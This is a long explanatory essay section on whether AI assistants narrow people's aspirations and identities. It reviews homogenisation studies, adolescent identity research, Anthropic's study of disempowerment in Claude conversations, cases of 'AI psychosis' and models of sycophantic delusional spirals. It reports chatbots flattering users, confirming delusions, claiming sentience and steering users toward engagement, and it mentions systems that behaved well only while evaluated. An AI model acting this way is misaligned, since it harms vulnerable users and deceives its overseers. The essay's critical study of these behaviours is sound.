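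Constant agreement from an AI gives people no reason to question themselves. Mina's assistant tells her that physiotherapy sounds like a great fit. Her aunt might have laughed and said that Mina can't stand touching strangers, which would have been rude but would have given her something to think about. People may also get used to having only as much friction as they find comfortable. They may then expect the same from other people, or withdraw from them, and so have less time for other things that matter to them. Manzini and colleagues add that, according to virtue ethicists, coping with other people's imperfections develops self-control, courage and empathy.

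Friction isn't always good for people. A bullied child has too much of it, and may grow more in the company of something patient. Manzini and colleagues worry that developers who optimise for immediate preferences will build nothing suitable for people who want to improve themselves, but they don't claim that everyone should use an assistant for this. A developer could make an assistant disagree more often, but it would only partly replace the aunt, because Mina can tell it to stop.

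### More ideas each, fewer between them

If many people ask the same few systems for ideas, their ideas may also become more alike. Researchers call this homogenisation. *Human Thinking under Plural LLM Assistance* (2026) explains that it can happen even while each person's work improves.

Suppose that without AI, each of the thirty pupils in Mina's class would consider four careers, mostly those of relatives and neighbours, and the class would consider fifty different careers between them. With an AI assistant, each pupil considers eight, but they all choose from the same list of twelve, so the class as a whole considers fewer than a quarter as many. Most pupils are probably better off. Those who would have been happiest in a career missing from the list are worse off, as are friends who would have heard about that career from them.

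The numbers are invented, but experiments have found a similar pattern in creative work. *Does AI Homogenize Student Thinking?* (2026) describes a 2024 experiment in which people who used ChatGPT each produced more ideas, but the group's ideas became more alike. It also describes an analysis of 2,200 college admissions essays, in which each additional human essay contributed more new ideas than each additional GPT-4 essay. Because GPT-4 wrote its essays itself, the analysis shows how varied the model's writing is, not how its help affects students who are writing about who they are.

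In *Human diversity fuels collective creativity that large language models cannot simulate* (2026), native and non-native English speakers wrote creative metaphors without AI, with ideas from AI, or with AI refining their own ideas. The non-native speakers contributed more variety to the pool of metaphors. When AI supplied the ideas, variety fell for everyone and the non-native speakers' extra contribution was no longer detectable. Both the variety and the extra contribution persisted when AI only refined people's own ideas. AI-supplied ideas generally earned writers higher ratings, so each writer had a reason to accept help that made the pool less varied.

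The loss may also be uneven across cultures. *What Is the Role for Humans in Creative Writing?* (2026) cites research in which AI support shifted culturally distinct writing styles towards those the model represents more strongly. If the same happens to ideas about how to live, people from less represented cultures could lose the most.

However, these experiments measured only what people produced, and someone who writes conventional metaphors can still have unusual ambitions. Salon's *AI is turning you basic* (2025) addresses aspirations more directly. In this commentary, researchers claim that using AI for guidance makes people's interests more conventional. That is close to what happens in Mina's class, but a magazine commentary is weak evidence for it.

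### Adolescence

Mina's age matters because adolescents are still working out who they are. The psychoanalyst Erik Erikson argued in the 1950s and 1960s that forming an identity is the central task of adolescence. He thought young people need a "moratorium", a period in which they can try out roles before making adult commitments. In 1966 the psychologist James Marcia built on this idea by using interviews to assess whether young people had seriously explored alternatives in areas such as work and religion, and whether they had committed to anything.

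| Identity status | Explored alternatives? | Made a commitment? |
|---|---|---|
| Diffusion | Little or not at all | No |
| Foreclosure | Little or not at all | Yes |
| Moratorium | Exploring now | Not yet |
| Achievement | Yes | Yes |

The usual example of foreclosure is a son who becomes a doctor because his parents always said he would. Such people may be quite content, so asking whether they are happy doesn't reveal foreclosure. Mina's choice of physiotherapy looks similar, with an assistant in place of the parents. She did read about five careers, but reading five summaries in an evening is fairly thin exploration, even if plenty of teenagers without AI do no more. Foreclosure needn't be permanent. Because Mina could reopen the question at twenty-four, the inertia she has developed by then may do more damage than her hasty choice at sixteen.

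Adolescents may be more open to influence than older people. *Adolescents & Anthropomorphic AI* (2026) notes that between 13 and 18 the drive for autonomy develops faster than critical judgement. El-Sayed and colleagues cite evidence that people are more impressionable in adolescence and young adulthood. According to *I am here for you* (2025), younger adolescents are also more likely than older ones to attribute human qualities to chatbots.

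Many children already ask AI about their futures. Common Sense Media's *AI Use by Tweens and Teens* (2026) surveyed 1,204 Americans aged 9 to 17 in March 2026. It found that 86 per cent had used AI and 24 per cent used it daily. Of the users, 49 per cent had sought advice on decisions about their future or goals, or about 42 per cent of all the children surveyed. The survey also found that 37 per cent of users had discussed feelings and personal problems with AI, and a quarter of those sometimes felt that it understood them better than most people do.

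Estimates of how many teenagers use AI companions depend on the definition. Common Sense Media's *Talk, Trust, and Trade-Offs* (2025) counted apps such as Character.AI and Replika, but also ChatGPT or Claude when teenagers used them as companions, for example to talk about their day. CSBA's *Report explains how and why teens are using AI companions*, from a Californian association of school boards, gives the survey's results for Americans aged 13 to 17: 72 per cent had tried a companion, 52 per cent used one at least a few times a month, and 13 per cent used one daily. Pew Research Center's *How Teens Use and View AI* (2026) used a narrower question, and 16 per cent of the same age group said in the autumn of 2025 that they had used chatbots for casual conversation. The 72 per cent in the first survey includes anyone who had tried a companion under its broad definition, so it does not show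 that three-quarters of American teenagers have an artificial friend.

None of these figures shows how AI affects a teenager's development. In the March 2026 survey, 54 per cent of daily users felt lonely at least some of the time, compared with 33 per cent of those who used AI less than once a month or never. The survey can't show whether lonely children turn to AI or whether heavy use displaces other ways of coping, though either may be happening. It also included no questions about exploration or commitment. Common Sense Media plans to repeat the survey with new groups of children, which will show how use changes but won't track any particular child's development. To find out whether AI encourages foreclosure, researchers would need to follow the same teenagers for several years and ask them questions like Marcia's.

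### When AI widens horizons

Now suppose that nobody in Mina's family stayed at school past sixteen, and that her town has a warehouse, a supermarket and a care home. Without the assistant, she would have considered three jobs. It tells her about five more, explains how to pay for a degree, and answers questions she would be embarrassed to ask a teacher. It seems perverse to call the missing seed bank a harm to this Mina.

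Critics who worry about this narrowing also see ways AI could help. Fazelpour and Magnani say that AI can also supply better ways of imagining one's life, and *Adolescents & Anthropomorphic AI* describes a real opportunity for teenagers who are isolated, anxious or without a trusted adult. *How artificial intelligence constrains the human experience* (2024) argues that AI both expands and restricts people's experience. Leuenberger says designers could build recommendation systems to broaden people's horizons, but thinks that in practice they build them to maximise engagement.

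Information and encouragement also have limits. Someone who hears about a profession may still be unable to afford the training. The careers system in Fazelpour and Magnani's first case offered girls role models while narrowing their idea of success. Encouragement given to everybody is no better a guide than Beth's constant praise. If Mina later says she never wanted anything else, this could be an adaptive preference.

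Still, the evidence suggests that the effect depends a lot on how people use AI. The participants who asked for hints did about as well alone as those who had never had help, and the writers who started from their own ideas still produced varied work. Mina could similarly list what she enjoys before she asks the AI, or ask it which jobs people in her town rarely hear about. A capable assistant would probably mention seed banks. But she has to think of asking, and teenagers with confident, well-informed adults around them may be more likely to.

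The effect also depends on what the assistant replaces. A girl with a good careers adviser and several aunts who talk about their jobs might consult the assistant instead and hear about fewer kinds of work. The same assistant could therefore widen the range of work considered by children who start with few options and narrow it for those who start with many. A study that reported only the average effect might find no change.

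## What has been observed among real users?

In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used company records to study 1.5 million conversations that people had with Claude outside any experiment. Claude is Anthropic's chatbot, and two of the four authors worked there. The researchers looked for what they call situational disempowerment, the extent to which people's beliefs about reality are inaccurate, their value judgements don't reflect their own values, or their actions conflict with those values.

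Anthropic's summary of the study illustrates the three categories with someone deciding whether to leave a job, a case close to Owen's. If the assistant gives him a wrong idea of what other work would suit him, it distorts his beliefs. If it leads him to give pay and job titles more weight than the creative work he really cares about, it distorts his value judgements. If it writes him a cover letter that leaves out his real motives, and he sends the letter unchanged, it distorts his actions.

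This is close to self-actualisation harm. Sharma and colleagues cite Carl Rogers to support their view that people have to discover their values for themselves, and they expect repeated small distortions to compound until someone's circumstances no longer reflect what that person cares about. But their definition is narrower in that losing a skill counts only if the person needed it to see the world accurately, judge it or act on their values, so forgetting how to navigate by the stars is harmless for someone with GPS. Mina, who never heard of seed banks, might not count either, because nothing she believed was false.

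### Potential harm and signs of real harm

Someone's values are rarely clear from a transcript, so Sharma and colleagues mostly measured the potential for disempowerment. They compare it to a doctor's control over a patient's access to medicines and much of what the patient knows about their own health, which creates the potential for harm even if the doctor behaves perfectly.

The conversations took place between 12 and 19 December 2025. The AI model Claude Haiku 4.5 first filtered out those with little relevance, such as purely technical ones, and those in which the user had malicious aims. A more capable model, Claude Opus 4.5, then rated the rest as none, mild, moderate or severe in each category. A case is severe if, for example, the AI confirms a delusion, the user trusts only the AI's ethical guidance, or the user lets the AI make decisions in many parts of their life. Another tool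 grouped similar conversations and summarised each group so the researchers didn't have to read people's chats.

Opus's ratings were within one level of a human's more than 95 per cent of the time. This is a fairly weak check on a four-level scale, since a program that always answered "mild" would be within one level of every rating except "severe". The filter also removed about a tenth of the conversations that should have reached Opus.

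| What the conversation might distort | Moderate potential | Severe potential |
|---|---|---|
| Beliefs about reality | about 1 in 245 | about 1 in 1,300 |
| Value judgements | about 1 in 210 | about 1 in 2,100 |
| Actions | about 1 in 113 | about 1 in 6,000 |

The most common severe problem, distorted beliefs, had a rate of 0.076 per cent. For a service with 100 million conversations a day, this gives

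0.00076 × 100,000,000 = 76,000 conversations a day

The figure counts conversations rather than people, and one troubled user might account for several. It is also based on the assumption that other chatbots and their users resemble Claude and its users, which Sharma and colleagues don't expect. Most importantly, it counts conversations that could distort someone's beliefs, whether or not they did.

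For conversations with at least moderate potential, Opus also looked for signs that the distortion had happened, such as regret or an action based on a false belief. It found signs of distorted beliefs in 0.048 per cent of all conversations and of distorted actions in 0.018 per cent. Some users had apparently adopted conspiracy theories and ended relationships because of them, and most of these users still believed the theories at the end of the conversation. Others had sent a partner or relative a message that Claude wrote and then regretted it, and the summaries include the phrase "It wasn't me". Anthropic describes this as reasonable evidence, but not confirmation, that people had acted on what they read.

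Opus found no case in which a value judgement had actually been distorted, the category closest to a change in worldview. This offers little reassurance, because the method could detect such a case only if the user recognised the problem and mentioned it in the same conversation, and someone whose values had really changed would have no reason to complain.

### Who seems most at risk

About 8 per cent of conversations on relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential in at least one category. The figure was about 5 per cent for conversations on society and culture, and about the same for those on health. It was below 1 per cent for software development, which made up about 40 per cent of all use. The overall rates therefore understate the risk for someone who uses an assistant mainly to talk about their life.

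Sharma and colleagues also rated four "amplifying factors", which are not harmful in themselves but might make disempowerment more likely. The most common severe factor was vulnerability, such as an acute crisis, which appeared in about 1 in 300 conversations. Severe attachment to the AI, such as a user saying they don't know who they are without it, appeared in about 1 in 1,200. Severe dependence on the AI appeared in about 1 in 2,500, and severe "authority projection", where the user treats the AI as a master or a god, in about 1 in 3,900.

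The potential for disempowerment mostly rose with the severity of each factor. Signs that disempowerment had actually occurred also rose, most steeply with attachment and authority projection. However, the same model rated both the factors and the outcomes from the same transcripts, so a dramatic conversation might have scored highly on both just for being dramatic.

In one group of summarised conversations, users claimed to be prophets, shamans or divine beings. Claude confirmed these claims in capital letters, and the users returned with larger ones. In conversations that could distort beliefs, the AI usually agreed with what the user already thought and rarely invented things outright. Most of these conversations escalated, but those about values tended not to. In those, users repeatedly asked whether a partner was manipulative or whether they themselves were in the wrong, and accepted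 the answer.

Anthropic concludes that users are not passive victims of manipulation, because they ask for these verdicts and scripts and rarely object to them. That seems to describe the transcripts accurately, but it is also a convenient conclusion for Anthropic, which makes the product. And asking for help, as Owen did when he wanted career advice, doesn't settle who is responsible for what follows.

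### Approval and the trend over time

Claude's users can give a conversation a thumbs up or a thumbs down. Anthropic keeps these rated conversations longer than others, so Sharma and colleagues used more than 500,000 of them to look for changes between late 2024 and late 2025. Moderate or severe potential became more common over the year, rising sharply around June 2025, but stayed below 10 per cent of the rated conversations.

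Sharma and colleagues don't claim to know what caused the rise. It coincided roughly with the release of Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4, but it continued over several months, which a single release wouldn't easily explain. People might have become more willing to confide in Claude. As the models improved, they might also have had fewer basic errors to complain about, so personal conversations would make up a larger share of those rated. A shift towards riskier topics isn't the whole explanation, because the rates also rose within those topics.

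Users gave a thumbs up more often than average to conversations with moderate or severe potential, in all three categories. Approval was below average where there were signs that a user's actions or value judgements had actually been distorted, but above average where users had come to believe something false. (Unlike the December sample, the rated conversations included some distorted value judgements.) So low approval seems to be a warning sign only when users realise that something has gone wrong.

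This supports the worry that training on immediate approval can miss harm. However, people who rate conversations may not be typical, and nobody knows how they would have rated a more careful reply. Sharma and colleagues also tested a preference model, a program that scores replies during training, on 360 artificial prompts designed to invite disempowering answers. Selecting the replies it scored highest did not much change how common such answers were. Anthropic had trained this model to favour helpful, honest and harmless replies, but that apparently wasn't enough to discourage disempowering ones.

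### Three people whose view of the world changed

Some people change far more than Owen did. Researchers and journalists call a long exchange with a chatbot a "delusional spiral" when the user becomes more and more certain of an outlandish belief. Newspapers often call the result "AI psychosis", which is not a formal diagnosis. According to *Psychosis in the Age of Large Language Models (LLMs)*, a review of the concept, reported cases often begin with practical use and move on to personal questions.

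Eugene Torres, an accountant with no history of mental illness, began using a chatbot for office work in early 2025. Within weeks he believed that he was trapped in a false universe and could escape only by unplugging his mind from it. He took more ketamine on the chatbot's advice and cut ties with his family. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2026), which retells his story from newspaper reports, adds that he came to suspect the chatbot of flattering him but kept spiralling. His case suggests that real people can be influenced by persuasion they see through, as the invented Zaire was by advertisements.

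Futurism's *Man Who Had Managed Mental Illness Effectively for Years Says ChatGPT Sent Him Into Hospitalization for Psychosis* describes a lawsuit against OpenAI by John Jacquez, a 34-year-old Californian, who alleges that ChatGPT's GPT-4o model drove him into a crisis that lasted months. Jacquez had been diagnosed with schizoaffective disorder and hospitalised for it before he used ChatGPT, but says he was stable from 2019 to 2024. He had used ChatGPT much like a search engine, but says it began to respond more like a friend after GPT-4o came out. While writing a book about spirituality, he came to believe that he had discovered a "mathematical cosmology", and by September 2024 he was in hospital. He says that in earlier episodes he had recognised his delusions and sought treatment, but this time he didn't notice that he was getting worse. The article doesn't show that a court has tested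 these allegations.

*Digital Echo Chambers* (Aquilina, 2026) describes a third case, a 13-year-old girl whose parents brought her to hospital after a week of confusion, bizarre behaviour and total insomnia. She had delusions of grandeur and heard the voices of ancestors and politicians. Her parents had found thousands of messages between her and a chatbot, going back three months. When she asked it about past lives and ancestral practices, its replies suggested that she had supernatural powers. She also had a low fever and cold symptoms, and her doctors carried out extensive physical tests, so the messages were not the only possible explanation.

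*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) examines 391,562 messages from the chat logs of 19 people who reported psychological harm, many of them from a support group. The researchers used an AI model to label the messages and checked a sample by hand. The model labelled 15.5 per cent of the users' messages as delusional and 21.2 per cent of the chatbots' messages as misrepresenting the chatbot as sentient. One person started out using a chatbot to write fiction and came to believe that it was a sentient version of one of the characters.

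Declarations of romantic interest and claims of sentience were much more common in longer conversations. Such messages may keep people talking, or people who talk for longer may be more likely to reach these subjects. Most of the conversations involved GPT-4o, an older model. However, *DelusionEval* (2026) tested newer chatbots on conversation histories from 18 people who had reported spirals, and found that the chatbots still produced the kinds of reply linked to spirals. It didn't test whether anyone would have believed those replies.

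### How agreement could turn into conviction

In the usual explanation, a user mentions a suspicion and the chatbot agrees. The user takes this as support and returns with a stronger version, and the chatbot agrees again. Chandra and colleagues built a mathematical model to find out whether this could happen only to a gullible user. Their simulated user updates her beliefs perfectly by the rules of probability, and her only mistake is to assume that the chatbot is impartial.

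Suppose vaccines are safe, but she is undecided about whether they are dangerous. In each round she says either that they are safe or that they are dangerous, with a probability that matches her current belief. The chatbot then finds two relevant facts and tells her one. Each fact has a 60 per cent chance of pointing towards safety and a 40 per cent chance of pointing towards danger, so each one she hears multiplies her odds by 0.6/0.4, or 1.5, in the direction it points. An impartial chatbot picks one of the two at random, so only 40 per cent of what she hears points to danger, and she gradually learns the truth.

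A sycophantic chatbot that never lies picks whichever fact supports the view she has just voiced. If she has said that vaccines are dangerous, it fails to find a supporting fact only when both point to safety, which happens 0.6 × 0.6 = 36 per cent of the time. So she hears a fact that points to danger 64 per cent of the time. If she has said that they are safe, she hears one only when both facts point that way, or 16 per cent of the time. Writing *q* for how strongly she believes in the danger, the chance that her next fact supports it is

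0.64*q* + 0.16(1 − *q*) = 0.16 + 0.48*q*

This is more than a half once *q* passes about 0.71. The threshold isn't in the paper, but it follows from the paper's settings. Conversation tends to pull her back towards the truth when *q* is below the threshold and push her further away when it is above. Starting from even odds, she would be more than 99 per cent sure that vaccines are dangerous after hearing twelve more facts that suggest danger than facts that suggest safety. Every fact would be true, as in Owen's year of discouraging facts about woodwork, but here her own remarks determine which facts she hears.

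Chandra and colleagues simulated 10,000 conversations of 100 rounds at each of several levels of sycophancy. Very few simulated users became 99 per cent sure of the falsehood with an impartial chatbot, but half did with one that always flattered them and could invent facts. Limiting the chatbot to true facts, or telling the user that it might be sycophantic, made spirals less common but didn't eliminate them. The model leaves out friends, newspapers and every other source of information, so it describes someone who hears about the subject only from the chatbot. It shows that agreement could be enough to cause a spiral in such a person, but it doesn't establish that agreement caused Torres's spiral.

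In *Technological folie à deux*, Dohnány, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2025) add that the chatbot also changes during the conversation. Everything the user has written becomes part of the input for the next reply, so a paranoid user tends to get a more paranoid chatbot. They simulated 300 conversations of ten turns, in which one copy of GPT-4o-mini played the chatbot and another played a user with some degree of paranoia. Each side's paranoia increased the other's, an effect they call "bidirectional belief amplification". No people took part, which is a serious limitation for a theory about people. Sharma and colleagues found the same sequence among real users, who sought agreement, got it and built on it, but they can't establish from their transcripts what those users would have believed otherwise.

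The loop may be especially strong for beliefs about oneself, because they are harder to check. A user who has doubts about vaccines can look up a clinical trial, but there is no comparable test of whether someone is a prophet or whether Owen is a practical person.

### Users who say it helped

Many people describe the opposite experience. Dohnány and colleagues cite research in which users reported feeling happier, gaining insights without being judged, and having fewer suicidal thoughts. Some reports are directly about identity. For example, some people in Yun and colleagues' research felt that the companion Day had helped them understand themselves.

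Studies of harm are not designed to find conversations that help people. On Sharma and colleagues' scale, a conversation that helps someone work out what they value is rated "none", as is one that neither helps nor harms them. Anthropic believes that the vast majority of use is beneficial. This may well be true, but the study did not measure benefit, so it cannot confirm this.

Help with self-expression can look like harm in a transcript. Suppose a man who freezes when writing about his feelings asks an assistant for a letter to his estranged brother. He reads the draft, replies "perfect" and sends it. Sharma and colleagues count readily accepted scripts for personal messages among the typical signs of action distortion, but the letter might express what he has wanted to tell his brother for ten years. If he tells the assistant the next day that it didn't sound like him, that is some evidence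 of harm, but if he never mentions it again, the transcript is consistent with either help or harm.

Reports of benefit have the same weaknesses as reports of harm. People who enjoy using a chatbot may credit it with insights they would also have gained from a walk or a diary, and someone in the early stages of a spiral might also report a wonderful insight. Sharma and colleagues cite two randomised trials that found no discernible long-term benefit to well-being, but a person can understand themselves better without feeling happier.

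### What logs and case reports can't settle

Many of the people harmed were already vulnerable. *Delusions and Harms Associated With AI Chatbot Use* (Morrin, Soundararajan and colleagues, 2026) analysed 185 reports that affected people, or their friends and relatives, had submitted to the Human Line Project, a support group for people harmed by chatbots. Clinicians judged that 102 of the reports described delusions, and about half of these also mentioned a chatbot validating the belief. Among reports that gave the length of use, the median was twelve months.

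Previous mental illness appears in 32.4 per cent of the reports, but the true figure is probably higher because the form for friends and relatives didn't ask about earlier diagnoses. Only 8.9 per cent of their reports mention one, compared with 54.7 per cent among people who reported for themselves. Many people had no known diagnosis, as in Torres's case, but some reports may have left out an illness.

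Illness can also come before heavy chatbot use. Palaniyappan and Krishnadas (2026), in *Chatbots, delusions, and treatment failure*, describe a 19-year-old man who believed that coded messages in online media were guiding him on a mission. He had already been diagnosed with psychosis when he began to spend most of his evenings with a chatbot. Shah and Morrin (2026), in *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot*, report a case in which drugs had brought on a psychotic episode and the chatbot appeared to reinforce the patient's delusions and contradict medical advice.

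These cases suggest that a chatbot might contribute to a psychosis without being its only cause. It might supply the content of a delusion that would have occurred anyway, make the delusion last longer, or keep someone from seeking help, as Jacquez alleges. Olisaeloka, Nunez and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence (AI) psychosis*, propose that a person's vulnerability and the chatbot's behaviour work together. This is plausible, but it makes the chatbot's share of the responsibility hard to measure, because neither factor may have been enough alone.

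A count of cases doesn't help much without a comparison group. Morrin and colleagues cite a figure of 900 million weekly ChatGPT users. Suppose, as an invented rate, that 1 in 10,000 people would have a first episode of psychosis in a given year without chatbots. Then about 90,000 of those users would have one anyway, and many would have discussed their delusions with ChatGPT beforehand. Chandra and colleagues report that the Human Line Project has documented almost 300 spirals. That count is compatible with chatbots causing no extra cases, but also with their causing thousands, because most people who come to harm have probably never heard of the project.

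Researchers' methods of finding cases also favour dramatic ones. Moore and colleagues left out logs that showed no sign of delusion, which made sense for describing spirals but means they can't say how the conversations they studied differed from other people's. Lawsuits favour dramatic cases even more strongly, because someone whose outlook changed completely but who kept their job and their health would have little to sue over. IBTimes UK's *ChatGPT Allegedly Told Woman She Had to Die* describes a suit over the death of Christian Faith Madison, aged 29, whose family allege that ChatGPT became her confidante, her lover and finally her God before she took her own life in 2025. OpenAI disputes the allegations.

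The timing of reports needs similar caution. In Morrin and colleagues' data, most of the harm began between April and September 2025. OpenAI admitted in April that an update had made GPT-4o too sycophantic, which could explain the timing. But the survey opened in August 2025, and people may have been more likely to report recent harm. The number of users was also growing. Sharma and colleagues' figures rose at about the same time for a different company's product, which suggests that a fault in one model can't be the whole explanation.

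Owen would probably not appear in any of this evidence. Most of his conversations would get a rating of "none" or "mild", because the assistant answered his questions accurately and he made the decisions. He wouldn't express regret, and he might well give the conversations a thumbs up. No doctor or lawyer would hear about him. Someone who followed his account for the whole year might notice that he had stopped mentioning woodwork, but Sharma and colleagues examined each conversation separately, and people also give up hobbies for reasons unrelated to AI.

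## How could the harm be detected, prevented or undone?

Researchers would have to compare someone like Owen with how he was a year earlier to detect the harm. They could survey him repeatedly, test his assistant, follow his conversations over time, or ask him afterwards whether he accepts how he changed. Each method misses something that another might detect.

### Looking for a slow change

Surveys are the most direct way to detect the harm. Researchers would ask Owen what he is like, what he values and what he hopes to be doing in five years, both before he starts using the assistant and every few months afterwards. They could use existing measures, such as the 20 traits in Li and colleagues' experiment or the 57 questions about values in Yun and colleagues' research. They would also need open questions, because no standard list of values covers something as specific as furniture.

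A series of surveys could show that Owen's aims had changed, but not why, since many 23-year-olds change their aims anyway. The surveys could also miss a change if he started comparing himself with different people. Once he works among people who can't put up a shelf, he may rate himself as practical as ever even though he no longer wants to make anything.

A researcher could test the assistant without human participants by writing two simulated users who describe themselves and their hopes identically, and running each through a hundred conversations with the assistant's memory switched on. One user would stay longer in conversations about office work, and the other in conversations about woodwork. If the assistant ends up recommending different careers to them, its advice probably depends on the length of the conversations rather than on what the users said they wanted. This test could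 have exposed the fault in Owen's assistant before he used it.

But a simulated user can't show whether a real person would change. Gabriel and colleagues also mention AI systems that stopped unwanted behaviour during an evaluation and resumed it afterwards, so a good result may not hold in ordinary use. El-Sayed and colleagues propose using language models to classify text as manipulative. In Owen's case, the classifier would have to read the whole year of messages together, because each one might pass on its own.

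A company could also monitor accounts for narrowing. One simple measure is the effective number of careers that the assistant suggests, where each *p* is one career's share of the suggestions:

effective number = 1/(*p*₁² + *p*₂² + …)

Suppose that in January 40 per cent of the suggestions to Owen are about furniture, 30 per cent about teaching and 30 per cent about office work. The effective number is 1/0.34, or about 2.9. If by December 90 per cent are about office work and 10 per cent about teaching, the effective number falls to 1/0.82, or about 1.2.

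The measure would flag Owen, but it would also flag a woman who has happily settled on nursing and asks about nothing else. Steering is more likely if the assistant's suggestions narrowed before the user's questions did, so it would help to know which narrowed first. Even then, the company would see nothing that happened outside the app, would have to keep a year of intimate conversations, and would be judging its own product.

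Only the last method lets the person judge the change. Owen could read a summary of his log and decide whether he accepts how the change came about. He might raise an objection that no outsider could make for him, but the method would miss people whose standards changed along with their aims. The wording of the summary could also affect his answer, since a heading such as "How your assistant steered you" would annoy almost anyone. Researchers could reduce both problems by asking people at the start which kinds of influence they would welcome, then showing them that answer alongside the summary.

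*Self++* (Piumsomboon, 2026), a design framework for AI in augmented and virtual reality, suggests tracking dependence, well-being and consistency with a person's stated values over weeks or months, and comparing choices made with and without the system's nudges. If people's results improve but they no longer regard the choices as their own, or can't explain them by their own goals, the system has failed to support their autonomy. This would be a useful addition to most tests of AI, which only measure whether results improved.

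### A trial that could find it

Because the methods have different weaknesses, a good study would combine them. Researchers could recruit 3,000 people aged 18 to 25 who already ask an AI assistant about their plans at least once a week, and randomly divide them into three equal groups, none of which would get an assistant designed to steer them. The first group would keep using an ordinary assistant. The second would use the same model, modified to ask for users' own ideas first, include options outside their usual subjects, and show them what it had stored about them. The third would keep using AI for work and study but stop consulting it about their lives.

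The trial would last a year, with a final follow-up after two years. At the start, participants would write a page about their hopes and fill in the questionnaires, and a friend would describe them. They would repeat the questionnaires every three months. At the start, after one year and after two, interviewers who didn't know which group each person was in would ask which paths they had seriously explored. A job would count if the person had talked to someone who does it, tried it or applied for it, but not if they had only read about it. After a year, participants would also read a summary of their conversations and say whether they objected to any of the influence.

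As a rule of thumb, a trial needs about 16/*d*² people in each of two groups to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference of *d* standard deviations between them. If 700 of the 1,000 people in each group stayed, this trial could detect a difference of about 0.15 standard deviations. If people dropped out at the same rate as in the four-week ChatGPT trial, about 390 would remain in each group, and the smallest detectable difference would rise to 0.20. Paying people to stay would therefore matter as much as recruiting them.

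If the first group explored less than the second, that alone wouldn't show harm, because some people stop looking once they have found what suits them. The evidence would be much stronger if more people in the first group than in the second also objected to the influence when they read about it. The average could hide opposite effects on people with many other sources of advice and people with few. The researchers would therefore need enough of both, and would have to commit to comparing them before seeing the results. Some people in the last group would probably keep asking AI about their lives in secret, which would make any effect look smaller.

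### Design changes and what they cost

Researchers can try some precautions before such a trial takes place. Gabriel and colleagues match their precautions to six ways an assistant might gain undue influence. They discuss the downside of limiting memory and the lack of research on what users experience as pressure. The other weaknesses in the table are inferences, mostly from the cases of Owen, Mina and Zaire.

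| Source of influence | Proposed remedies | Cost or weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Familiarity and apparent trustworthiness | Avoiding "I think" and "I feel"; a non-human voice; limits on memory, personalisation and frequency of use | A less useful assistant |
| Apparent authority | Labelling search results; letting users highlight a claim and see sources; more tentative language | Every discouraging fact Owen heard would pass a check |
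| The user's vulnerabilities | Age and identity checks; a safe mode; monitoring for signs of distress; reminders to take a break | Less privacy, and no access for some teenagers who would benefit |
| False or misleading information | Search, citations, watermarks and advice to check facts | Little effect on a selection of true facts |
| Hidden aims | Public documentation; telling users when and how the assistant is trying to influence them | Zaire understood the advertisements and still began to doubt |
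| Emotional pressure | Restrictions on flattery, bullying and gaslighting | Designers first need to learn what users experience as pressure |

Memory is the hardest of these choices. If an assistant forgets everything, what Owen says on one bad Saturday can't affect its later replies, but it also can't detect in September that he hasn't mentioned woodwork since March. A compromise would be a memory that he can read and correct, in which his remarks about himself expire after a month or two unless he renews them. Maintaining it would take some work, and many people wouldn't bother.

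Disclosure works only if it is complete. Gabriel and colleagues imagine a fitness assistant that claims to optimise for the user's health but also optimises for engagement, or treats health as a means to engagement. The claim is partly true, so users are less likely to notice what it leaves out. An honest notice to Owen would have to say that the assistant favours subjects that keep him talking, and a company willing to admit this would probably find it easier to change the assistant.

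For Mina, whose assistant has no hidden aim, a delay might do more good. Gabriel and colleagues cite research on "cognitive forcing functions", which make people think before they accept a machine's advice, sometimes just by delaying the advice. A careers assistant could ask Mina to list three jobs and whom she might talk to about them before suggesting any itself. This would give her some practice at thinking for herself, but it would also annoy her, and she could switch to a rival that answered at once.

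Researchers can use technical methods to look for the cause inside the AI system, either by analysing whether its training gives it an incentive to manipulate or by examining its internal workings for signs of deception. Gabriel and colleagues caution that understanding the workings of such large systems is at an early stage. A reliable lie detector would be valuable, but it would detect nothing in Owen's case, because his assistant didn't lie to him during the year. Analysing incentives looks more promising for him, because the problem is his assistant's incentive to prolong conversations.

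### Assistants built for reflection

Most of these remedies restrain an assistant, but researchers have also tried to build systems that help people examine themselves. *InnerPond*, from Seoul National University, draws on a theory that the self consists of many inner voices that can talk to one another. The system uses AI to turn a person's concerns and hopes into separate characters, such as "Myself, Yearning for Creative Freedom" and "Myself, Desiring Financial Abundance", and shows them as lotus leaves on a pond. The user can edit the leaves, arrange them, and have them talk to one another. The designers first considered a group chat like a debate, but dropped it because it suggested that one voice had to win.

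Seventeen young adults in South Korea who were choosing between two careers tried the system. Most participants accepted most of the leaves that the AI wrote for them, and nine kept the whole set. Every participant then added detail by answering the system's questions. Twelve also added leaves of their own, and one deleted "Myself, Anxious about Success" with the words "This is not me". Sixteen were interviewed two weeks later, and several described lasting insights. One had realised that when jobs were scarce, anxiety led her to apply for posts she didn't want.

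The study was a design exploration with a single session and no comparison group, so it can't show that the system works better than a diary or a talk with a friend. Another participant's experience shows how hard it is to tell insight from influence. He at first denied that "Myself, Lacking Expertise" was part of him, but after talking to it he decided that he might have been suppressing that anxiety. He may have been right, or an AI-written character may have talked him into a new doubt about himself. The researchers acknowledge that such characters are not neutral and may shape how people understand themselves, and that adolescents and people in poor mental health may be especially at risk.

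Piumsomboon's framework extends the idea of supporting reflection over months and years. It requires that users can see how the system is influencing them, that its support adapts and fades as they become more capable, and that they can refuse or reverse what it does. One of its nine roles for AI, the "Purpose Amplifier", helps people notice when they are drifting away from the life they intend. Owen could have used such a prompt in the spring. However, Piumsomboon presents the framework's claims as hypotheses for others to test, and the account of two students who benefit from the system is fictional.

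### What developers have promised

Developers' own rules vary in how well they cover gradual change. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), a public description of how the company wants its models to behave, includes red lines that apply wherever people use them. In the October edition, OpenAI promises not to let anyone use its models for targeted or large-scale manipulation, or to undermine human autonomy. This would cover a government that used a free tutor to shape its pupils' politics. It covers Owen's case less well, because nobody was using the model to change him.

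The document groups specific risks under misaligned goals, execution errors and harmful instructions. An assistant that pursued long conversations at Owen's expense could count as having a misaligned goal, but the document's example is an assistant that deletes files when asked to tidy the desktop. Anyone could spot that mistake the same day. OpenAI also says that its models don't yet fully reflect the document.

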